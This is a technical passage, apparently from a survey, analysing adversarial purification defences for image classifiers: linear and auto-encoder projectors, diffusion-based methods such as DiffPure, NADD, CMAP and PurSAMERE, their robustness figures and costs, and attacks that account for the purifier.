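Random noise spreads its squared length evenly over all n directions on average, so the projector keeps a fraction k/n of it. For MNIST, with n = 784, a projector with k = 20 keeps 2.6% of the squared length, or 16% of the length. With k = 100, it keeps 36% of the length. For any k, the projector leaves a perturbation within its subspace unchanged.

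The table uses invented data in which the i-th principal component has variance 20/i². The perturbation has an L2 length of 2.8, the same as a shift of 0.1 in every MNIST pixel. All entries are average squared errors.

| Components kept, k | Detail discarded | Random perturbation retained | Total | Total if the perturbation lies in the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.60 | 0.05 | 3.65 | 11.44 |
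| 20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 8.79 |
| 44 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 8.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 8.01 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 7.86 |

Against random noise, keeping k = 44 components is best. Each extra component lets through another 0.01 of noise, so it is worth keeping only if it carries more than 0.01 of natural variance.

The last column has no such optimum. If the attacker can always place the whole perturbation inside the subspace, the total error keeps falling as k grows, and the projector with the lowest error copies its input. A small k still helps in a way that squared error doesn't measure. It leaves the attacker fewer directions to choose from, and those are the main ways in which natural images differ, so a change along them is more likely to be visible.

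The same split governs detection. The reconstruction error of the attacked image is

‖(x + δ) − P(x + δ)‖² = ‖(x − Px) + (δ − Pδ)‖²

which depends only on the part of the perturbation that the projector removes. The classifier receives only the part that the projector keeps. A perturbation inside the subspace therefore escapes both detection and repair. A milder form of this problem produces MagNet's dip at middling confidence.

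### How small a perturbation can a detector catch?

Natural images also have reconstruction errors, so a detector's threshold must be above nearly all of them. For illustration, suppose the squared error of clean images follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% puts the threshold 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, at 17.7. A perturbation δ that is perpendicular to both the subspace and the image's own residual x − Px adds ‖δ‖² to the squared error. The detector therefore flags an image with an average clean error only if ‖δ‖² exceeds 7.7, which corresponds to an L2 length of about 2.8.

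A better model might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold is then 1.13, and a length of about 0.36 is enough. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, the earlier length is a shift of about 25/255 per pixel, and this one is about 3/255.

The gain comes entirely from the smaller spread. A model with a mean error of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would be just as sensitive, because a constant error can be subtracted. In practice the mean and standard deviation tend to fall together, since a model that reproduces texture poorly has large errors on images full of grass or hair and small ones on plain backgrounds.

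At these lengths the detector catches only about half of the attacks, because half of all images have a below-average reconstruction error before the attack. For the detector to catch 99.5% of attacks, the perturbation would have to be 3.9 long with the first model and 0.51 with the second.

Perpendicular perturbations are also a favourable case for the detector. An attacker can point the perturbation against the image's residual, which at first lowers the error. The first model's residual has an average length of 3.2, and a perturbation in the opposite direction could reach a length of 7.4 before the error crossed the threshold. A linear projector would remove that perturbation, so purification would still work, but a system that uses the projector only to detect attacks would pass the perturbed image to the classifier.

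Yang and colleagues compared clean and attacked images using the loss of a variational auto-encoder, which combines reconstruction error with a divergence term. Attacks raised the loss clearly on MNIST but less clearly on CIFAR-10, which has more varied backgrounds. Hsu and colleagues suspected that poor image generation had limited their mutual-information detector on CIFAR-10.

### Why a more accurate model may not help

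These calculations hold the perturbation's direction fixed while the model improves. But a low error on clean images can mean either that the model has learned what natural images look like or that it copies whatever it receives.

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) describe the problem geometrically. Suppose the natural data lie on two lines in three-dimensional space, the x-axis and the y-axis. A linear projector that preserves both lines must preserve the whole plane containing them. The point (1, 1, 0) then has zero reconstruction error, although it is 1 unit from the nearest natural point. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness, after the join, the smallest flat space that contains every component of the data.

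Too little capacity causes the opposite failure, in which the model keeps the directions that all the components share and drops those specific to one of them. This raises the error on natural inputs and especially harms purification, since the dropped directions may be the ones that separate the classes.

The ideal output set is the two lines and nothing else, which requires a non-linear model. It also requires a training signal that penalises copying. For a clean input s and a perturbed version s̃, Yamaç and colleagues add the loss

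d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where ŝ is the reconstruction of s̃ and d is a distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, as in a denoising auto-encoder. The second pushes it away from the perturbed input. If the perturbation has length 2 and α is 0.5, the push applies only when the output is less than 1 away from the perturbed input. A perfect reconstruction of s is 2 away, so it incurs no penalty.

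Yamaç and colleagues report that this loss improves anomaly detection, but they did not design it for adversarial attacks. Their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the perturbations sampled in training, and an attacker can search for perturbations outside them.

A narrow bottleneck doesn't reliably prevent either failure. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional auto-encoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. The model was too limited to reproduce the digits well, and its lowest error on a training digit was 8.47. The researchers also decoded a code from outside the region that the digits occupied. The resulting image resembled none of the three digits, but the model reproduced it almost perfectly, with an error of 0.014. In other runs, such regions of low error appeared in one training epoch and vanished in the next, which makes the fault hard to rule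 out by testing.

It is also hard to remove a perturbation without losing natural detail. *MANI-Pure* (2025) finds that adversarial perturbations lie mostly in the high frequencies, the rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Edges and fine texture are also high-frequency, so a filter that removes all high frequencies damages them too. In diffusion models, the noise level controls this trade-off, and *NADD* warns that too much noise destroys an image's overall content as well as the perturbation.

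According to *Adversarial Purification via Super Resolution and Diffusion* (2025), purified images can differ from the originals more than adversarial images do, which is a concern even for clean inputs. In its examples, diffusion purification removed a key object from one clean photograph and distorted the texture in another. A classifier then labelled a bubble as an obelisk and a terrapin as a mud turtle.

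### What the usual measures miss

Pixel error gives equal weight to all changes of the same length. Turning eight black pixels white has a squared error of 8 and could close the top of a 4, making it a 9. Brightening every pixel of the image by 0.1 has a squared error of 7.84 and leaves the digit legible.

Perceptual measures such as LPIPS are less sensitive to harmless shifts in texture, but they can still miss a small detail that the label depends on. The pretrained network behind them is also vulnerable to adversarial attack, so two images may be much more or much less similar in its features than they look.

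A projector can achieve high accuracy, which is what the defender ultimately cares about, without producing natural images. In *Reconstructive Training for Real-World Robustness in Image Classification* (2022), Patrick, Geyer and colleagues trained an auto-encoder on pairs of attacked and clean ImageNet photographs. Their loss combined pixel error with the loss of a fixed VGG19 classifier on the reconstruction. The table shows accuracy for the version trained on FGSM examples, against attackers who did not know about the auto-encoder.

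| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, no defence | 72.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| VGG19, with the auto-encoder | 66.5% | 75.2% | 70.9% | 67.7% |
| InceptionV3, no defence | 70.5% | 13.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| InceptionV3, with the auto-encoder | 66.6% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 62.3% |

With the auto-encoder, VGG19 was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy under FGSM even exceeded its accuracy on clean images without a defence. Patrick and colleagues explain that FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the auto-encoder learned to use. This advantage disappeared when the attacks targeted InceptionV3, although the auto-encoder still helped a great deal. Accuracy alone wouldn't show how much of the success came from restoring the photographs and how much from using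 the label information in the perturbation.

This auto-encoder's bottleneck removed perturbations but also blurred the images, so Patrick and colleagues added a skip connection that carries the output of the first encoder block directly to the last decoder block. They added no others, to avoid giving the attack more routes to the output.

Since none of these measures is sufficient, some defences change what the projector has to preserve.

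### A-VAE: realistic faces without a pixel loss

The trade-off is severe in face recognition, because small details distinguish one person from another. In *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* (2020), Zhou, Liang and Chen argue that pixel loss is the wrong training signal for a purifier because it rewards the network for preserving everything in the input. This does no harm during training, when all inputs are clean, but at test time the network also preserves the perturbation.

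Their model, A-VAE, is a variational auto-encoder whose loss contains only the Kullback-Leibler term and a discriminator's loss. At test time it works as follows:

1. Shrink the 128-by-128-pixel photograph to 32 by 32, which removes fine detail and much of the perturbation.
2. Encode the small image and draw 1,000 latent codes, restricted to codes that are likely under the standard Gaussian.
3. Decode each code into a full-size face, with newly generated detail.
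4. Keep the face with the smallest pixel distance from the original input.

The last step uses pixel distance again, but only to choose among generated faces. Zhou and colleagues avoided comparing features there because a feature extractor is itself vulnerable to attack.

No term in the loss compares the output with the input, so any resemblance has to come from the architecture, which includes a skip connection, and from the final selection. When Zhou and colleagues shrank the inputs to 16 by 16 pixels, the output seemed not to depend on them, and the generator produced faces like an ordinary GAN. Larger inputs improved accuracy on clean images but widened the gap between accuracy on clean and attacked images. Input size therefore plays much the same role as k in the linear projector.

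The test was to decide whether two photographs show the same person, using 6,000 pairs, half of which did. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | No defence | A-VAE, defence-unaware | A-VAE, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 45.2% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 24.5% | 75.3% | 55.2% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.3% | 82.8% | 57.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8% | 61.0% | – |

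Zhou and colleagues call the defence-unaware attacks "gray-box". Under white-box attacks of size 8/255, the system is right only slightly more than half the time, though still far more often than with no defence. These figures may be too high, because PGD, normally the stronger attack, did slightly less damage than FGSM, which suggests that its gradients were poor.

Clean accuracy rose from 99.2% to 100% on pairs showing different people but fell to 92.7% on pairs showing the same person, so the average understates the loss on same-person pairs. The generated faces look realistic, but some are no longer recognisable as the original person.

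Zhou and colleagues tested the argument against pixel loss in an ablation, reported in a supplement. Adding pixel loss to A-VAE lowered accuracy under defence-unaware FGSM of size 8/255 from 75.3% to 72.7%. Using pixel loss without the discriminator lowered it to 38.2%, but this version also received the full 128-by-128 image, because it couldn't generate sharp faces otherwise. The small drop in the first comparison suggests that shrinking the input image mattered more than removing the pixel loss.

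Zhou and colleagues also tested A-VAE on perturbations that a perfect projection would keep. They took five gradient steps on a face's latent code, instead of its pixels, to push the recognition system towards the wrong answer. The generator can produce the resulting image, so the change is like a perturbation inside the subspace of a linear projector. A-VAE reached 66.7% accuracy on these images, compared with 57.0% for the best rival. Its sampling and its bias towards likely codes may have pulled some of them back towards more typical faces. The attack also changed some faces noticeably, and the defence failed on those.

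### Training the decoder and the classifier to agree

Yang and colleagues instead tried to make the reconstruction show when the classifier is wrong. In work published between 2022 and 2024, they attached a classifier to the latent code of a variational auto-encoder and trained the encoder, decoder and classifier together. They aimed for semantic consistency, meaning that the classifier's label for a code should match what a person sees in the image decoded from it.

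With this defence, an attack that changes the label must also change the decoded image. If the classifier labels an attacked 7 as a 2, the reconstruction should look like a 2 and will differ greatly from the input. At test time, the defence adjusts the pixels, within a limit, to make the input and its reconstruction agree again. An ordinary auto-encoder may still reconstruct the attacked 7 as a 7 with little error, so the adjustment would have little to correct.

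Yang and colleagues derive a condition under which this works. Suppose that a person would give x the same label after any change of size up to τ, and that the auto-encoder reconstructs x with error κ, which is at most τ. The attacker adds δ and the defence adds a correction ε, each no larger than (τ − κ)/2. If the corrected image has a reconstruction error of at most κ, then

‖reconstruction − x‖ ≤ κ + (τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 = τ

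A person would therefore give the reconstruction the original label, and the classifier does too, by semantic consistency. A suitable correction ε always exists, because setting ε = −δ restores the clean image.

On MNIST, with τ = 85/255 in L∞ and a hypothetical κ of 25/255, the defence would withstand perturbations of up to 30/255. Perfect reconstruction would raise this to 42.5/255. The result links reconstruction quality directly to robustness, but it is hard to apply as a guarantee. In L∞, one badly reconstructed pixel can push κ above τ, and no one can check that a decoder and a classifier agree on every possible code. The search for ε may also fail.

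The experiments compare two models: a standard auto-encoder with an attached classifier, and the jointly trained variational auto-encoder. The correction minimises either the reconstruction error alone or the full variational loss. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under BPDA, a white-box attack that computes gradients as if the correction left the image unchanged. The L∞ limit was 50/255 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

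| Dataset | Standard, reconstruction error | Variational, reconstruction error | Variational, full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% / 77.4% | 99.3% / 68.0% | 99.2% / 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.2% / 3.7% | 86.0% / 49.8% | 84.8% / 60.2% |
| SVHN | 93.0% / 7.7% | 90.7% / 66.7% | 86.3% / 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 0.7% | 78.5% / 43.0% | 78.0% / 47.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard auto-encoder produced better-looking reconstructions than the variational one but gave almost no protection, so pixel fidelity was the wrong target there. MNIST is a partial exception, since the standard model did better under BPDA when both minimised only the reconstruction error. But under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 3, its accuracy fell to 20.8%, compared with 67.1% for the variational model.

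On harder datasets, the correction made the models much less accurate on clean images. The variational model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 91.8% before any correction and almost 14 points lower with the full-loss correction. A larger model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, fell from 72.4% to 43.0% on clean images and reached only 16.9% under BPDA. Yang and colleagues suggest correcting an image only when its reconstruction changes a lot during the correction, which would leave many clean images uncorrected but bring back the problem of choosing a threshold.

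Another attack was designed to fool the classifier while keeping the variational loss favourable. Giving more weight to the loss weakened the attack, and the defence's accuracy hardly changed. The perturbations that succeeded seemed more closely related to the image's content, as one would expect when the decoder and the classifier agree.

### AMRM-Pure: predicting hidden patches

An auto-encoder can copy a perturbation because its input includes the pixels it has to reproduce. A masked auto-encoder divides the image into patches, hides some of them, and predicts the hidden patches from the visible ones. It can't directly copy a perturbation in a hidden patch, so its error is low only if the hidden patches are consistent with the visible ones.

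*AMRM-Pure* (2026) purifies an attacked image by repeatedly changing its pixels in the direction that lowers this prediction error, within a fixed limit. The model predicts each hidden patch using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each visible patch contributes. In one clean photograph of a roll of tape, the model predicted a hidden hole mainly from a similar hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack, it gave high weight to distant patches with different colours and shapes.

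The paper supports this with a lower bound on the prediction error for attacked images. The bound rises with the change in the attention weights, but it includes only half of the error on clean images and subtracts a constant, so it doesn't prove that an attack must raise the error. The evidence that attacks do raise it comes from experiments on 150 images from three datasets, in which the error and the change in attention rose together as the perturbation grew.

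One version of the defence uses a plain masked auto-encoder, and the other uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns from masked images. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under a white-box PGD attack of size 8/255, with exact gradients averaged over the defence's random choices.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network that fills in hidden regions | 82.6% | 6.8% |
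| Masked auto-encoder | 88.6% | 40.5% |
| MaskDiT, adding noise and removing it | 91.1% | 43.0% |
| MaskDiT, minimising patch error | 92.0% | 50.6% |
| MaskDiT, minimising patch error, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 62.1% |

The two middle rows for MaskDiT use the same model, so the gain of about 7.6 points over ordinary diffusion purification comes from the patch error. The convolutional network's failure shows that hiding part of the image is not enough. The fine-tuned version is trained with the classifier's loss on attacks against the purifier and classifier together, so part of its robustness comes from adversarial training, as with AdvAE. It also transfers to another classifier, reaching 54.2% robust accuracy when placed in front of a ResNet-50 that was not used in the fine-tuning.

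These figures depend heavily on the choice of attack. The version without fine-tuning kept 83.4% accuracy under BPDA but 50.6% under exact gradients. Yang and colleagues' white-box results rely on BPDA, so a more exact attack might lower them too.

*AMRM-Pure* also reports a test of the obvious countermeasure, an attack that keeps the prediction error low. It looks for an image x′ that minimises

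(1 − α) · L_rec(x′) − α · L_cls(x′)

where L_rec is the prediction error, L_cls is the classifier's loss, and α sets the balance. At α = 0.1, the prediction error was only 0.04, but the classification loss was 0.19, too low for a strong attack. At α = 0.9, they were 0.19 and 4.4. (The printed signs of the classification losses are inconsistent, so these are magnitudes.) The paper concludes that the two goals conflict and that no value of α achieves both.

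The test is too weak to support that conclusion. At α = 0.9, the prediction error contributes 0.019 to the objective and the classification loss contributes 3.96, so this should be nearly an ordinary attack on the classifier. Yet the defence without fine-tuning had 87.2% accuracy under this attack, compared with 50.6% under standard PGD. This is probably because the formula evaluates the classifier at x′ rather than at the purified image, so the attack doesn't account for how purification will change x′. An attacker also only needs an image that the purifier's search leaves in the wrong class, even if its prediction error isn't the lowest possible.

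## Diffusion models as projectors

A diffusion model is a denoising auto-encoder trained at many noise levels. The network D(y; σ) takes a noisy image y and the noise level σ, and training minimises the average of

‖D(x + σε; σ) − x‖²

over training images x, standard Gaussian noise ε and a wide range of σ. Predicting the noise instead, as the diffusion classifiers described earlier do, is equivalent. By the denoising identity derived earlier, D(y; σ) − y is σ² times the score of the noised data, so one network supplies the direction of rising density at every scale.

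To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in steps. The simplest rule for going from σ to a lower level σ′ is

y′ = D(y; σ) + (σ′/σ) · (y − D(y; σ))

If σ falls from 1 to 0.8, the step keeps 80% of the estimated noise, and the network then estimates the noise again from the slightly cleaner image.

The earlier example, with clean data only at −1 and 1, shows why small steps help. At σ = 2, an optimal denoiser moves an input of 1 to 0.24 in one pass, but many small steps take it to 1. The steps can also end at the wrong point. If the clean value is 1, the added noise makes it negative 31% of the time at σ = 2, 16% at σ = 1 and 2% at σ = 0.5, and the steps then lead to −1. *NADD* calls this purification error.

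### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this generator into a projector called DiffPure. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), they were the first to purify images by running a diffusion model forwards and then backwards, although Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time. DiffPure works as follows:

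1. Choose a time t* between 0 and 1, where 0 means no noise and 1 means almost nothing else.
2. Replace the input x with √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
3. Denoise in steps of 0.001 from t* back to 0, adding a little fresh noise at each step.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The main CIFAR-10 tests used t* = 0.1, or 100 denoising steps. The standard noise schedule for this model then gives α = 0.90 and noise equivalent to σ = 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

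When Nie and colleagues left out the fresh noise in the third step, clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suggest that a deterministic path is easier to attack. If so, part of DiffPure's protection comes from unpredictability rather than a better projection.

### How much noise hides a perturbation?

Consider a clean image x and its attacked version x + δ, each with Gaussian noise of level σ added. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two noisy versions is the average, over noisy copies y = x + σε of the clean image, of the log ratio of the two densities:

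(‖σε − δ‖² − ‖σε‖²)/(2σ²) = (‖δ‖² − 2σ ε · δ)/(2σ²)

The term containing ε averages to zero, which leaves

D_KL = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker changes every one by 8/255, the L2 length of δ is 1.74 and its square is 3.02. The table gives the divergence in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It also shows how often an ideal observer who knew x and δ could tell which of the two images lay under the noise, compared with half the time for guessing. The last column applies the same formula to a natural feature, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that is 0.25 brighter than it would otherwise be.

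| Noise level σ | Divergence, perturbation | Ideal observer is right | Divergence, 16-by-16 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (DiffPure) | 52 nats | over 99.99% | 830 nats |
| 0.25 | 24 nats | 99.97% | 384 nats |
| 0.5 | 6 nats | 95.9% | 96 nats |
| 1 | 1.5 nats | 80.8% | 24 nats |

No denoiser or classifier that receives only the noisy image can do better than this observer, so the noise limits what a perturbation can achieve. But the limit is weak. Even at σ = 1, the perturbation could change the probability of a given label by up to 0.62, and at DiffPure's own setting the noise alone provides almost no guarantee.

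DiffPure must therefore rely mainly on its denoiser. The denoiser isn't given δ, but it treats an ordinary perturbation as part of the noise because the perturbation matches no pattern in the training images. A perturbation that resembles natural detail would be more likely to survive.

The noise that hides the perturbation also hides small details of the image. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels with a contrast of 0.25 has a squared length of 3.0, almost the same as the perturbation, so it is about as hard to detect. The large patch remains easy to detect at σ = 1. The denoiser therefore has to invent small features, such as an eye or the edge of a wing, based on the larger shapes that are still visible.

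On a 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet photograph, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 4/255 has 16 times the squared length of the CIFAR-10 perturbation, so hiding it equally well takes four times as much noise. But an object that fills the same share of the picture covers 64 times as many pixels as in CIFAR-10, so its outline also survives more noise. In *NADD*'s reconstructions of a panda photograph, the type of diffusion model used in DiffPure began to lose fine details, such as a bamboo stick, at a noise level of σ = 4 in the model's units. At σ = 16, the panda was no longer recognisable.

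Nie and colleagues support their method with two theorems. The first shows that the divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images shrinks as noise is added, but it doesn't give the rate. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the output is simply the attacked image. It is therefore a reason to keep t* small, but not evidence that purification brings an image closer to the original. The bound is also very loose, since one of its terms is about 27 at t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, while the perturbation has a length of 3.5 on the same scale.

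### DiffPure's accuracy

Perturbations aimed only at the classifier hardly affected DiffPure. In the 2022 tests, AutoAttack reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%, but with DiffPure the classifier labelled 89.6% of the same attacked images correctly, compared with 89.0% of clean images.

In a white-box test, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the whole system, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs. Storing every denoising step would have taken too much memory, so they computed the gradients by solving a second equation backwards through the process. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best classifier of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and perturbations of 4/255, it had 67.8% clean and 40.9% robust accuracy. The gradients were not exact, and later tests with stronger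 attacks gave considerably lower figures.

Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* depended on the attack and lay between 0.075 and 0.15. The defender has to choose t* without knowing the attack, as with the number of steps in Defense-GAN.

Nie and colleagues also compared DiffPure with one-pass and search-based projectors on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs. The classifiers decided whether a person was wearing glasses or smiling. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under BPDA with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

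| Projector | Glasses | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Variational auto-encoder | 99.4% / 0.0% | 93.6% / 0.0% |
| GAN, search from scratch | 97.8% / 10.8% | 93.5% / 3.4% |
| GAN, encoder then search | 99.4% / 26.4% | 93.7% / 0.8% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% / 75.0% | 90.6% / 40.4% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.8% / 90.6% | 87.6% / 59.1% |

The ranking on attacked images is nearly the reverse of the ranking on clean ones. NVAE, a large and accurate variational auto-encoder, preserved clean images almost perfectly but gave no protection, presumably because it also reproduced the perturbation. Adding a search to the GAN's encoder improved the fit to clean faces but removed most of the encoder's robustness.

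### Attempts to remove more of the perturbation

One way to permit more noise is to steer the denoising back towards the input. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* describes two such methods, which guide each step with the attacked image. This gives the denoiser access to the perturbation, so the limit calculated above no longer applies, since it holds only if the denoiser receives nothing except the noisy image. *NADD* reports that one of these methods pulls the output so close to the input that it reconstructs the perturbation.

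The table gives results for three later methods that tackle the problem in different ways, all tested on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacks are all PGD, but the gradients they use differ so much that the last column can't be used to rank the defences.

| Method | Gradients used by the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
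| DiffPure, as reported in *NADD* | averaged over random runs | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| NADD | full, averaged over random runs | 90.2% | 59.5% |
| CMAP | through a diffusion process that stands in for the search | 88.7% | 74.6% |
| PurSAMERE | as if purification left the image unchanged | 85.7% | 69.1% |

**NADD**, from January 2026, keeps the guidance but switches it off before the end. It works in four stages:

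1. Add noise up to σ = 16, far more than DiffPure uses.
2. Choose a target by moving a short random distance away from the input.
3. At each denoising step, mix the model's own direction with a pull towards the target. The pull weakens as the noise falls.
4. Below a set noise level, remove the pull and let the diffusion model finish alone.

The last stage is essential, because robust accuracy was close to zero when the pull was left on throughout. The best cut-off against L∞ attacks was σ = 0.585, and stopping the pull earlier lowered clean accuracy. The cut-off, more than the initial noise, therefore plays the role of t* in DiffPure. The initial noise of 16 would destroy most of a small image, but the pull restores its content.

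On ImageNet, NADD reached 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.1%, well above the 59.5% in the table, so 59.5% is the better guide to its robustness. *NADD* leaves attacks tailored to its correction step for future work.

**CMAP**, introduced in December 2024 in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, searches over a consistency model's latent codes. It adjusts ten random codes for 200 iterations so that the images generated from them match the input pixel by pixel and in local structure. A vote then decides the label.

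A consistency model's code has as many numbers as the image, so a long enough search can reproduce nearly any image. CMAP therefore penalises codes whose mean and variance differ from those of the Gaussian noise the model was trained on. A weak penalty gave 91.5% clean accuracy and 65.1% robust accuracy. The chosen penalty gave 88.7% and 74.6%, and a strong one gave 80.7% and 71.2%.

CMAP had higher robust accuracy than DiffPure, even though its purified images were further from the originals. After the PGD attack, the mean squared error between the purified and clean images was 0.0101 for CMAP and 0.0047 for DiffPure. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the attack itself accounts for at most 0.001, so both methods move the image much further from the original than the attack did.

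That accuracy is hard to trust, because the attack doesn't compute gradients through CMAP's search. Doubling the AutoAttack limit from 8/255 to 16/255 didn't lower accuracy, which went from 78.7% to 80.7%, so the attack was probably not targeting the defence effectively. The paper also tests its own attack, which searches the code space for harmful images and lowered accuracy to 68%, but that attack's objective applies the classifier to the attacked image rather than the purified one. CLIPure, another search-based defence, lost all its robust accuracy once an attack computed gradients through the search.

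**PurSAMERE**, from February 2026, adds no noise to the image that it classifies. It uses noise only to measure how natural a point is, by the expected reconstruction error described earlier. Hoang and colleagues divide this error by σ² and show that, for small σ and an image with n values, it is approximately

R(x) ≈ n + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² · tr(∇s(x))

where s is the score and tr(∇s) is the sum of the second derivatives of the log density. The middle term vanishes at peaks and troughs alike. The last term is negative at a peak and positive at a trough, so minimising R favours peaks.

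The search runs through 232 noise levels, from σ = 50 down to 0.01, with four fixed noise samples at each level. At every level, it moves 1.5 units in the direction that raises the error fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the image. If the image is then more than a set radius from the input, the search pulls it back. Hoang and colleagues also train the classifier on a mixture of original and purified images.

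| Search radius (L2) | Clean | Defence-unaware PGD | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

A full perturbation of 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so even the smallest radius is large enough to undo it. Yet a larger radius greatly improves accuracy against the white-box attack, while slightly reducing it against the defence-unaware one. Tuning the radius on defence-unaware attacks would therefore select the smallest of the three values, which is the worst against the white-box attack.

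Because the white-box attacker knows the fixed noise samples, PurSAMERE gets none of DiffPure's protection from randomness. But the attacker's gradients are approximate, and exact gradients might lower PurSAMERE's accuracy sharply, as they did for AMRM-Pure.

### Cost compared with one-pass auto-encoders

On a V100 graphics processor, the CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.055 seconds per image on its own and 10.6 seconds with DiffPure at t* = 0.1. Defense-VAE had needed about 0.009 seconds per image, and PuVAE less than 0.001. The hardware, images and batch sizes differ, but those differences are too small to explain a gap of a thousand times or more. Nie and colleagues themselves rule out DiffPure for real-time use.

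NADD narrows the gap by taking fewer, longer steps. On a newer H100 processor, it purified an ImageNet photograph in 1.08 seconds with 29 steps, while DiffPure took 4.13 seconds. A later variant of DiffPure that purifies each image eight times took 47 seconds.

The two search methods need more computation than DiffPure, which makes 100 forward passes. For each CIFAR-10 image, CMAP runs 200 iterations on ten codes, which takes 2,000 forward passes and 2,000 backward passes. PurSAMERE needs 1,856 of each, because it computes two gradients for each of four noise samples at 232 levels. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so with networks of equal size, either search would take roughly 60 times as much computation as DiffPure. Running the codes or noise samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

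Diffusion projectors need only clean images for training, whereas Defense-VAE needs examples of particular attacks. DiffPure used existing diffusion models without further training, and the same model worked with several classifiers. But someone must already have trained a good model on the right kind of image. The CMAP experiments covered only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because training a consistency model on all of them takes so much computation. MagNet's tiny CIFAR-10 auto-encoder would train in a small fraction of the time.

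### Removing perturbations that protect people

Perturbations can also protect the people in photographs. DreamBooth fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of someone so that it can produce new pictures of that person. To prevent this, people can add perturbations to their photographs before publishing them. Anti-DreamBooth computes these perturbations by repeatedly fine-tuning its own generator and adjusting the photographs with PGD to make the fine-tuning fail.

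Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tested four such protections against an imitator who purifies the photographs before fine-tuning a generator on them. They purified with DiffPure, the related GrIDPure, and two ordinary smoothing filters available in free software. None of the protections remained effective after purification. The test favoured the protections in one respect, because whoever computed the perturbations had full access to the generator and knew the text prompt used in fine-tuning.

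GrIDPure is designed to preserve content that would be lost if a large amount of noise were added at once. It divides a photograph into overlapping squares of 256 by 256 pixels, adds and removes a small amount of noise many times, and blends each result with the previous one. But the simple filters also work, so an imitator doesn't need a model of the data manifold. The protective perturbations often form visible stripes and contain abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which smoothing removes easily.

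These protections correspond to defence-unaware attacks, since their designers did not optimise them to survive a purifier. A protection optimised against both the generator and the purifier might last longer, but its user could not change it after publication, while an imitator could wait for a better purifier. One of the four, HF-ADB, was designed with filtering in mind and concentrates its changes in the high frequencies. Chen and colleagues found that its perturbations resisted purification better than the others did, but failed to protect the person's identity even in unpurified photographs.

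## Attacks that take the projector into account

A projector P followed by a classifier f forms one larger classifier, f(P(x)). An attacker who knows both parts can follow the gradient of the whole. By the chain rule, this gradient is

Jᵀg

where g is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the projected image P(x), and J is the matrix of derivatives of the projector's output with respect to its input. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes every direction in which the projector ignores a change, so the attacker spends the whole perturbation on changes that reach the classifier.

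With the linear projector P, an attack that takes P into account can be much stronger than one that ignores it. Suppose P keeps 20 of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions, and the classifier's score is wᵀx, with w spread evenly over all directions. Without the projector, a perturbation of length ε along w shifts the score by ε‖w‖. With the projector, the same perturbation has 2.6% of that effect, but one of equal length along Pw has 16%. A test that ignores the projector would therefore suggest that the attacker needs a perturbation 39 times as long as before, when 6.3 times is enough.

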